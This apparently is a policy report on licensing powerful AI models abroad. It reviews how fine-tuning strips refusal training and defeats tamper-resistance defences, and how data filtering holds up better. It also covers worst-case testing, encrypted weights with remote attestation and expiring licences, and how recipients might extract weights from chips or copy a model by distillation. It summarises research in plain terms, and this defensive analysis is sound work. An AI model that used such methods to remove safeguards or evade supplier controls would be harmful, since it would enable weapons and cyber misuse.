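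Intact models also refuse less often than the figures in the table suggest. In a pilot test that Hadley describes in CTC Sentinel, Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, each only once and without follow-up. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time and gave a warning but then answered another 15 percent of the time. The share of requests that succeeded was 17 percent when the person stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the person claimed to be a researcher. Two models in the sample that had been stripped of refusal training complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

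Removing refusal training adds less harm when the original model already refuses few harmful requests. Lee and colleagues left one Mistral model out of their experiments because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of harmful requests as released. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, so removing its safeguards would add much more harm.

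Refusal rates measure how willing a model is to answer, but a willing model may still give wrong or useless answers. A small model stripped of its refusal training might produce a confident plan for attacking a water utility that would not work. Lee and colleagues checked more than 91,000 answers for explicit refusals and had a separate AI model judge whether each answer was safe. The two methods disagreed on about 11 percent of the answers, mostly ones that contained no recognisable refusal but were rated safe. A low refusal rate can therefore overstate the danger.

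Refusal rates can also understate the danger, because an answer that opens with a warning may still provide what the person asked for. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of 18 leading models' answers to questions about biology, found that nine partly complied with questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. A simple count of refusals misses this partial compliance. The study concludes that refusal rates are a misleading measure of safety and can even rank models in the wrong order. Experts would need to judge the content of the partial answers to determine whether they would have helped anyone make a weapon.

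Removing refusal training can also damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and looked only for the most harmful version, one 8-billion-weight model's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent. The resulting model would agree to almost anything but be of little use to an attacker. This damage was avoidable, because for each of the 21 models they also found a harmful version that stayed within the limit. A state with its own engineers and chips could keep trying until it had a version that no longer refused and worked nearly as well as the original.

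## Safeguards designed to survive modification

Developers have tried two main ways to make safeguards survive modification. They can train a finished model to resist harmful fine-tuning, or they can keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Neither approach has yet produced a model that would stay safe if a determined owner with good engineers tried to modify it, but keeping dangerous material out has held up much better in tests.

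### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which developers rehearse attacks while they train the model. It works in a cycle:

1. The developers start with a model that already has a safeguard, for example one in which they have scrambled the internal activity that bioweapons topics produce.
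2. They make a temporary copy and carry out a short attack on it.
3. They measure how much of the forbidden ability the copy has regained.
4. They discard the copy and adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.

Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times to protect against the recovery of weapons knowledge. A model that produced only gibberish would resist every attack, so the training also has to preserve ordinary abilities. Roughly, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

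*4 × (forbidden ability regained after a rehearsed attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary abilities)*

The paper used multipliers of 4 and 1 for both biology and cybersecurity. Raising the first multiplier makes the safeguards more resistant to tampering but usually makes the model less capable.

They applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and tested it on a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions known as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work without being dangerous themselves. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. The team then attacked the protected model in up to 26 different ways. These are the results for biology, in percent:

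| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity questions before the attacks | Biosecurity questions after the attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Best of four other methods | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

All the methods seemed to work before the model was attacked, but only TAR kept the score near the level of random guessing afterward. Averaged over biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR also lowered the general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a state that wants the model mainly for ordinary work.

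TAR did much less to keep the model refusing harmful requests. After a smaller set of attacks, 63.9 percent of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR version and 72.5 percent against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's rating for ordinary conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would spend only a small fraction of what it had cost to train the model, since anyone with a larger budget could train a model without safeguards. By default, their attacks ran for 500 fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. That limit is reasonable for a criminal with a rented chip, but a recipient state could easily run far more steps and still spend very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

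### Retesting the defences

The best-known check on these defences is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in December 2024. Xiangyu Qi, who led the study, had shown in 2023 experiments how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal activity on harmful questions into random noise. They used the protected models that the original teams had published.

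Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original tests of TAR five times each to allow for chance variation between runs. The published scores fell within the range they found, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their results correctly. But in all three tests, the highest-scoring of the five runs raised the biosecurity score from about 25 percent to more than 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise also failed. Under two of the three settings its developers had tested, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as it was without the defence.

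An attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result, so the average over many attacks is the wrong figure for judging security. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this average in their main results. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of breaking a defence, five independent attempts have about a two-thirds chance of breaking it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Qi and colleagues also found evidence that neither method had removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text it was supposed to remember largely restored its score on the questions it was supposed to have forgotten. The new data did not contain the missing information, so it must still have been in the weights. A health ministry adapting a TAR-protected model to local medicine might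 therefore bring back the weapons knowledge without meaning to.

The ministry might also find the protected model annoying to use, since one version of TAR responded poorly to harmless biology questions. The TAR model complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

Qi and colleagues think some of these defences may make attacks harder, and they recommend that developers state exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover a burglar who owns the safe and has years to work on it, which is closer to the position of a state holding licensed weights.

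In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested a wider range of defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, covering TAR, RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster and SEAM. Vaccine and Booster also prepare the model for simulated attacks. SEAM instead tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that got an answer a separate AI model judged harmful.

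None of the five defences stopped harmful fine-tuning. After it, an undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 77 percent of requests. With a defence, the share was between 50 and 76 percent, and TAR did best. Kuo and colleagues then tried two simple, well-known methods that require no further training, mainly on TAR and SEAM. On one set of requests, the more effective method raised the share of harmful answers from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent for TAR. On another set, it rose from 0 to 96 percent for SEAM.

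The figures for TAR are less certain, because the paper gives both 33 and 77 percent for what appears to be the same test on a third set of requests. Even if the lower figures are correct, TAR's resistance may come partly from the damage it does to the model. The TAR model scored 47 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68 percent for the original and 63 percent for SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues propose an extra training stage that developers can combine with the other defences. When added to TAR, it cut the share of harmful answers to 43 percent after fine-tuning and 67 percent after the simpler method. Like Qi and colleagues, they attribute the remaining failures to the harmful knowledge that stays in the weights. Their results also agree with those of Hossain and colleagues, who made all 21 of their models harmful, including the five with special protection.

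### Leaving dangerous material out

If the problem is that the knowledge remains in the model, a developer can try to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to bioweapons.

The filter had to sort hundreds of millions of documents with little computation. It first searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the rest. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues removed all of the rest, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. Filtering with the classifier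 took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On a version of the WMDP biology questions designed to prevent lucky guesses, they scored no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the forbidden topics, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so this was a more than tenfold improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled a leading defence added after training.

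This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it has one major limitation. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with a question. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's activity on these topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both harmful fine-tuning and access to the right documents.

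O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents could read them, so the model may not add much. That is fair for a single paper, but less reassuring for a recipient state with its own laboratories and libraries, because much of a capable model's value lies in reading hundreds of papers and working out which parts apply to the problem.

They also tried replacing the missing facts with wrong ones. Another AI model rewrote the biology papers to include errors, and the team added these versions to the training data. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on questions about the filtered material, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false papers.

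### How far filtering might scale

A model with 6.9 billion weights is tiny next to anything a state would want to license. The tests used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the models' original training, so the filtered models withstood extra training equal to about one part in 1,800 of the original. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 10,000 steps probably cost about $200. For a model of 500 billion weights, the same amount of text would take:

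*3.05 × 10⁸ × 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP*

Sixteen H100 chips could do that in about 15 hours, using less than a tenth of the computation that a state would have to report under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models could take much more computation than this, because they stopped after 10,000 steps. Nobody seems to have established how the amount changes with model size. A larger model may need more text to catch up, or it may learn faster because it already knows more about neighbouring subjects.

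The newest study, *DETER* (November 2026), used still smaller models, of up to 1.03 billion weights, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. *DETER* then tested suppression, which adds updates during pre-training that push the model away from the subject. With suppression, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much but still only 0.01 percent of its pre-training data.

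These figures look far worse than those from *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Matching a small model at predicting medical text is easier than answering expert questions correctly, and medicine overlaps with far more of the ordinary text that the filter leaves in. The researchers who ran the medical experiment warn that their results may not carry over to dangerous subjects or to larger models. There does not yet seem to be a published repetition of the *Deep Ignorance* tests on a larger model, so the case for filtering a leading model relies on extrapolating from smaller ones.

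Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, the most expensive stage. A supplier that already has a finished model would therefore have to train a second one for export without the dangerous material, or leave the material out for everyone, including its own vaccine researchers. Tse and colleagues mention that developers might avoid this by confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model during pre-training and withholding those parts when they release the rest. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

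Filtering pre-training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge of how particular viruses spread comes from a fairly distinct body of papers, but the ability to find a flaw in a water pump's software comes from general programming skill, which a developer could hardly remove and still have a model worth licensing. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training texts produce which abilities. Some leading developers say that they filter their pre-training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. A recipient or inspector would have little to check such a claim against.

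### Willingness and ability

A model gives dangerous help only if it is willing to answer and able to answer well. Refusal training affects its willingness, while filtering its training data affects its ability. Later training that teaches the model something new also affects its ability. Making a model more willing and making it more able are separate risks, though people often group them together as "removing safeguards", and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

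If a model has detailed knowledge of industrial software but refuses to help attack it, removing the refusals is enough to make it dangerous, and this takes little money or effort. Refusals are just as easy to remove from a model whose training data was filtered to exclude dangerous knowledge, but the resulting model still lacks the crucial facts. Making it useful for weapons work would also require suitable data, longer training and someone who can tell whether its answers are right.

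Fine-tuning can also add an ability that the original developer never tried to withhold, as when ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned a model for military intelligence. Refusal training does little to prevent this, because the recipient is not asking the original model to do anything harmful. The quality of the data and the original model's capability limit what fine-tuning can add, so a more capable model is a better starting point even if its safeguards are perfect. Licensing officials therefore have to consider what the recipient could turn the model into, as well as what the model can do on delivery.

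### Worst-case testing

A developer can measure both risks before it hands over the weights. In worst-case testing, it acts as an attacker would. It removes its own model's refusals, trains the model to be as dangerous as possible in a chosen field, and tests the result.

Suppose a developer sets 100 practice exercises in finding flaws in pump software. The numbers here are invented:

- The model as shipped completes 3, because it refuses most of them.
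- The stripped model completes 40.
- The stripped model completes 55 after further training on similar exercises.
- The best model that anyone can already download completes 50 after the same treatment.

A developer that tested only the shipped model would report a score of 3. Removing the refusals raises the score by 37 exercises, and the added training raises it by another 15, to 55. Releasing the weights adds 5 exercises compared with what attackers already have. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 55 exercises would allow someone to do, which the score does not measure.

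OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems.

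They then compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold for both biological and cyber risk. It might have added slightly to what was already possible in biology with open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance it. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

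The company was judging its own product, which it wanted to release. Even so, the approach is much more informative than a refusal rate, because it tests what the weights make possible. The main weakness is that the result depends on how well the testers imitate an attacker. They may have had better chips than most criminals, but a state could spend longer, have secret data, or use training methods that nobody had invented in 2025. The test therefore gives a good estimate of the danger at the time, but doesn't guarantee that the danger will stay at that level.

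At first, few other developers seem to have done the same. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reported that public disclosures did not suggest that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for instance, generally did not publish measurements of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite the paper as finding that this gap widens as models get larger, so results from small models probably understate the danger of removing a leading model's safeguards.

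The comparison with o3 is also out of date. When gpt-oss came out in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by a year or less, some of them now have abilities similar to those OpenAI thought needed special protection then. A developer that repeated the gpt-oss study on one of today's strongest open-weight models could not count on a similar result.

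Each strong open-weight release makes the comparison with other open-weight models easier to pass, so a developer also needs to report the absolute result.

### The November 2026 framework

The framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is the fullest attempt so far to turn these findings into rules for developers. Developers lose their external safeguards once the weights are public, so the framework has them do nearly all their safety work before release.

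Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release on four factors together:

- where people will run the model and what oversight exists there;
- who might misuse it;
- what dangerous abilities someone could get out of it;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

A model's abilities should be measured by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, which requires worst-case testing. The framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open weights, so a model may count as too dangerous to publish even if the same model, with the same scores, would be acceptable on the developer's own servers.

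Possible users can be divided into four groups, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations whose money, data and expertise match the developer's. A public release reaches all four groups at once. A licensed transfer to a state at first reaches only that one recipient, but states belong to the most capable group.

The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict it to approved users, and take further precautions. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and reassess. Developers who later change the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use should test the affected parts again.

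Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the framework's example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but once the weights were public, the only protection left from the staging was whatever the partners had found and fixed.

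The framework is voluntary, and a company that publishes open weights helped to write it. Developers make an overall judgement on the four factors, with no formula for combining them, so two developers could in good faith put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest point in any such judgement is that tests of whether safety training will last can mislead. They therefore want developers to attach wider margins of uncertainty to risk estimates for open-weight models. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its release, the framework's only remedy is to rely on hosting sites, defenders and others who might be able to limit the damage.

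## Giving access abroad while keeping control of the weights

A supplier can still stop people from using a dangerous model if nobody else has a readable copy of its weights. It can offer the model from its own servers, run it in a data centre on the recipient state's territory, or give the recipient encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock. All three are forms of revocable access, meaning that the supplier can, at least in principle, end the access without the recipient's cooperation. The table compares them in order of how much the recipient holds, from least to most.

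| | Supplier's servers | Supplier-run data centre in the recipient state | Encrypted weights on the recipient's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file | The supplier, at home | The supplier, on the recipient's territory | The recipient, in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, which sends them only to approved chips |
| Who runs the external safeguards | The supplier | The supplier | The recipient, using software the supplier has approved |
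| What the supplier can switch off | The model, within hours | The model, unless the host state seizes the site first | The model, when the current licence runs out |
| What the recipient keeps afterwards | The answers it received | The answers, and perhaps the building | The answers, the chips and a file it cannot read |

### The supplier's own servers

The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier can end hosted access. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison's script got its last normal reply just over four and a half hours later.

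A supplier can also restore access in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable 5 followed on 1 July for Anthropic's direct customers, and soon afterwards for people using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic had meanwhile added guardrails that blocked some cybersecurity requests, and these applied to every user at once.

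The recipient depends on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a US order as the country's first known use of export controls on a particular leading model. The order covered software that connects through an API as well as people who log in directly.

Cutting off one state's access is harder than cutting off everyone's. A supplier knows which accounts belong to a foreign ministry that signed a contract, but the ministry could buy access again through a company in a third country. Many companies have also built AI models into internal tools and automated agents, so the supplier may not know who is using the model.

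The recipient can't see which model is answering. Fable 5 users, for example, know when Opus 4.8 has answered instead only because Anthropic tells them. If an agreement promised access to a particular model, the recipient would need evidence that the answers came from it. If it promised the supplier's best model, the recipient would also need evidence that the supplier wasn't keeping a better one for itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines more than 20 ways of checking compliance with AI rules, including rules on sharing access. One technical solution is for the supplier's chips to sign a certificate that links each answer to a specific model. According to the paper, a limited open-source version of this already exists.

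### A supplier's data centre on foreign soil

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. Such an arrangement can give the host state a reliable share of computing capacity and let it keep its data in the country.

This arrangement does not give the host state control of the computers. The Korea Times opinion article *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) argues that most governments legislate on where data are stored because that is the easiest part of "AI sovereignty". A state that keeps its data at home still loses control of them if they are processed on someone else's machines. Some governments may therefore refuse the arrangement for sensitive work. *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks,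 describes a European Commission proposal to sort public-sector cloud services into four tiers. The top tier requires full EU ownership, which would exclude a data centre owned by an American supplier.

Moving servers abroad does not take them outside the supplier state's law either. The June order covered all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under a similar order, a supplier-run data centre in Abu Dhabi would have to cut off its Emirati customers and any Emirati staff who used the model. The Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls referred to the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The last two terms concern what happens to an item after it has left the United States.

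The supplier's main worry is the site itself, because the host state's police can enter the building, its courts can give orders to local staff, and its enemies can attack the site. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and nearly hit a third. According to The Korea Times article, this was the first time a commercial data centre had been a military target.

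If relations break down, the supplier has a remedy that Russia lacks at Bushehr. It can store the weights encrypted and keep the key at home, which makes a stolen disk useless. But the chips hold unencrypted weights while the model is running, so the supplier has to shut the machines down before the host's engineers reach them. That takes seconds if the connection still works. A host state planning a seizure would probably cut the connection first, so a careful supplier would program the machines to stop whenever they lost contact.

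### How a chip gets the key

Since 2025 Google has offered its closed Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run on servers in a customer's building without an internet connection. Google announced that Confidential Computing, a security feature of NVIDIA's chips, would protect the customer's prompts and the model. This is the nearest commercial equivalent to licensing encrypted weights. Neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have published terms for an in-country deployment that specify who holds the encryption keys and what happens to the weights when the contract ends.

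Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for chips in small devices, the developer encrypts each model with its own random 256-bit key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many to guess. A recipient could copy the encrypted file but could not read any copy without the key. Anyone who obtained the key could decrypt every copy, so the supplier has to protect a 32-byte key instead of a 500-gigabyte file.

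The recipient's chips need the model's decryption key to run the model, but the recipient's staff must never see it. In the *Tessera* design, the device maker gives each device a public key and a matching private key, which it burns into the chip. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The supplier can therefore encrypt the model's key for one particular chip and send it over an ordinary connection.

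Before doing so, the supplier wants to know what software the chip is running. A licence for encrypted weights could work like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file to the recipient.
2. The recipient's chips start in a protected mode and load software that the supplier has approved. It includes input filters as well as the program that runs the model.
3. The chips calculate a hash of that software and send the supplier a signed report containing it.
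4. The supplier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved version.
5. If so, the supplier sends the model's key, locked for those chips. They decrypt the weights inside their protected area and start answering requests.

The signed report and the check on it are called remote attestation. If the recipient removed a single line from a filter, the hash would change and the supplier would withhold the key. The supplier could therefore enforce external safeguards on encrypted weights, whereas a recipient of ordinary weights can delete those safeguards. If an official asked the model to attack a city's water pumps, the filter would block the request on the recipient's computers. The supplier would not learn of the attempt unless the approved software reported it. Few governments would accept software that sent their officials' questions abroad,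 but they might agree to report how many requests were blocked.

Chips that can do most of this are already on sale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt all traffic between them. The operating system cannot read the protected memory, and the NVIDIA chips release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the slowdown from such protection is under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

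The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Such tests could let an inspector examine a model without taking a copy of it.

Most customers, however, use Confidential Computing to hide their data from the cloud company that runs the servers, and that company has a reputation to protect. In a weight licence, the supplier would be hiding the model from a state that owns the building and the machines and controls the police. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for Huawei's AI chips, comes closer to this situation. It assumes that the model owner and the data owner don't trust each other, and it gives each a separate key.

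The task is harder if the recipient wants to fine-tune the model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, protected chips are easier to use for running a model than for training one. The supplier would also have to decide which changes the approved software permits, since fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Encrypted weights best suit a state that will use a model as delivered, and are much less useful to one that wants independence.

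### Licences that expire

Attestation can control whether a model starts, but it can't stop the model later. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for chips from the British company Graphcore in which the owners of the data and code can go offline once they have released their keys. That is convenient for a company renting computers for a week, but a supplier that wants to be able to withdraw a model needs to grant permission that expires.

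An expiring licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or perform a set amount of work. Counting work is probably safer, because the supplier does not have to rely on a clock in the recipient's building. The 16 H100 chips in the earlier example, running a model of about a trillion weights, produce 1,500 tokens a second:

*1,500 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 130 million tokens a day*

A licence for 4 billion tokens would last about a month at full speed, or two months if the ministry used half the capacity. If the supplier did not send a new licence when that one ran out, the chips would erase the key and the recipient would be left with a file it could not read.

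Short licences give the supplier more control but make the service less reliable. If a supplier decided to end access at a random moment during a 30-day licence, it would have to wait 15 days on average for the licence to expire. With a one-day licence, it could stop the model almost as quickly as on its own servers. However, a broken cable that prevented renewal could also shut down a hospital system within a day.

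Refusing to renew a licence has a large advantage over taking something back, because nobody has to enter the recipient's country. Libya delayed the return of its uranium for a month by refusing to let a plane leave. With an expiring licence, delay hurts the recipient, because the model stops working unless the supplier renews it.

A nuclear fuel lease resembles an encrypted model licence in that the recipient uses something it does not own. But delivered fuel works whether or not the owner agrees, so the owner can only apply pressure by withholding the next delivery, which other suppliers can replace, as they did at Tarapur. Only the supplier of an encrypted model can issue a key for it, although the recipient could switch to another developer's model, perhaps a slightly weaker one that is free to download.

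Expiring licences are much less developed than the other parts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a technical design for "offline licensing", which disables AI chips that lack a current licence from a regulator. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support a minimal version within a year, through an update to their built-in software. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed linking the licence on a chip to the terms of the chip's export licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still describes offline licensing as something governments may choose in the future. According to a 2025 proposal for American export controls published on rebuilding.tech, checks on a chip's location could come soon because chips already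 have the necessary functions, but other mechanisms may need years of research to be secure.

These proposals license the chip, whereas a weight licence would need to cover only one model. If a state's chip licence lapsed, it would lose everything it ran on those chips, including hospital software unrelated to the agreement. If the supplier instead withheld the key for one model, the state could still use the chips for other work.

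Baker and colleagues also describe a version of chip licensing in which inspectors would know what was running but could not stop it. Some of the recipient's own chips would issue the licences, and the inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. This would be easier for a recipient to accept, but the supplier would again have to ask the recipient to comply.

### What the owner of the chips can do

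A licence for encrypted weights works only as long as the state that owns the chips cannot extract a secret held inside them. In NVIDIA's system, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's main memory, and the chip controls which programs may read them. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that encrypting this memory would slow the chip down too much, because it reads the weights constantly. This protects well against someone who breaks into the server's software, but its protection is less certain against someone with physical access to the server.

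Hardware security has protected ordinary products fairly well. iPhones use it to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised (CNAS, 2024). People once routinely bypassed the iPhone's protection, but according to research that Baker and colleagues cite, publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. Regular updates made much of the difference, and a supplier could require an update before renewing a licence.

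After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues nevertheless judged the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related functions. These discoveries are partly a sign that people are looking for flaws, but Baker and colleagues also found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products.

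Some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chip, because they are in the circuits or in memory that nobody can rewrite. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. A single recipient would have far fewer. At the same price, replacing the chips in a national service of 500 would cost $15 million, which a supplier might well pay to keep control of a leading model.

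Unlike the graduate student, a recipient state can keep the machines for years, buy spares to practise on and employ specialists. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security and AI, list protection against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem. According to the January CNAS report, the defences required depend on whether the holder of the chips is minimally, covertly or openly hostile. A recipient that still wanted its licence renewed would have to work in secret, but after a break with the supplier it could attack the machines openly.

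Inspections can make secret work riskier. Baker and colleagues suggest seals that show tampering, cameras, and random checks on the chips. Belfield expects auditors to look for tampering with a chip's security features. Scher and colleagues' draft would at first rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to large chip clusters, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms.

Another approach is to put the security in a separate device. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that both sides would examine and then attach to the chips to record samples of the chips' communications. It could be simpler than an AI chip and therefore easier to secure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more ambitious version, in which a guarantee processor on the device would make checkable claims about what the AI chip had done and would do.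 This is still a proposed technology.

All these defences have to hold every time, because one successful extraction is permanent. If someone tricks a hosted model into helping with an attack, the supplier can block the trick the same day, but a recipient that extracts the readable weights from one chip has an ordinary copy and can ignore the filters and the licence from then on. The earlier calculation for 20 recipients assumed that leaks were independent, but if the recipients all used one type of chip, an extraction method found by one could work for the rest. A recipient that lost its licence could also keep the encrypted file in case somebody found such a method later.

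Encryption would still prevent many ordinary losses, such as the LLaMA leak. A supplier can therefore expect protected chips to work well against careless officials, disloyal employees and most criminals. The chips are much less reliable against a state that has its own chip engineers or an ally with them.

### Learning from the model's answers

Even without a model's weights, a recipient can also copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. In an early example from 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model, which cost less than $500 to generate. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a claim that outsiders could not easily check.

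A licensed model would produce plenty of text for training another model. A national service generating ten tokens a second for each of 5,000 officials could produce 305 million tokens, the amount of biology text in the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning experiments, in less than two hours. A state could then fine-tune an open-weight model on that text without having to report it under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

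A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can look for accounts that ask millions of systematic questions and close them. If the model runs on the recipient's chips, the token allowance might be the supplier's only safeguard, and the example's monthly allowance of 4 billion tokens is 13 times the amount needed to train another model on the answers. A smaller allowance would also hamper ordinary use, because the answers from a ministry's daily work are equally good for training.

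A new model trained on another model's answers learns only from those answers. If filters block questions about dangerous viruses, the answers will not teach it about them. Filters are much less effective at keeping it from learning general skills. A model that writes software for a tax office produces thousands of examples of good code, and a state could train a new model on them and use it to look for flaws in a water pump's control system.

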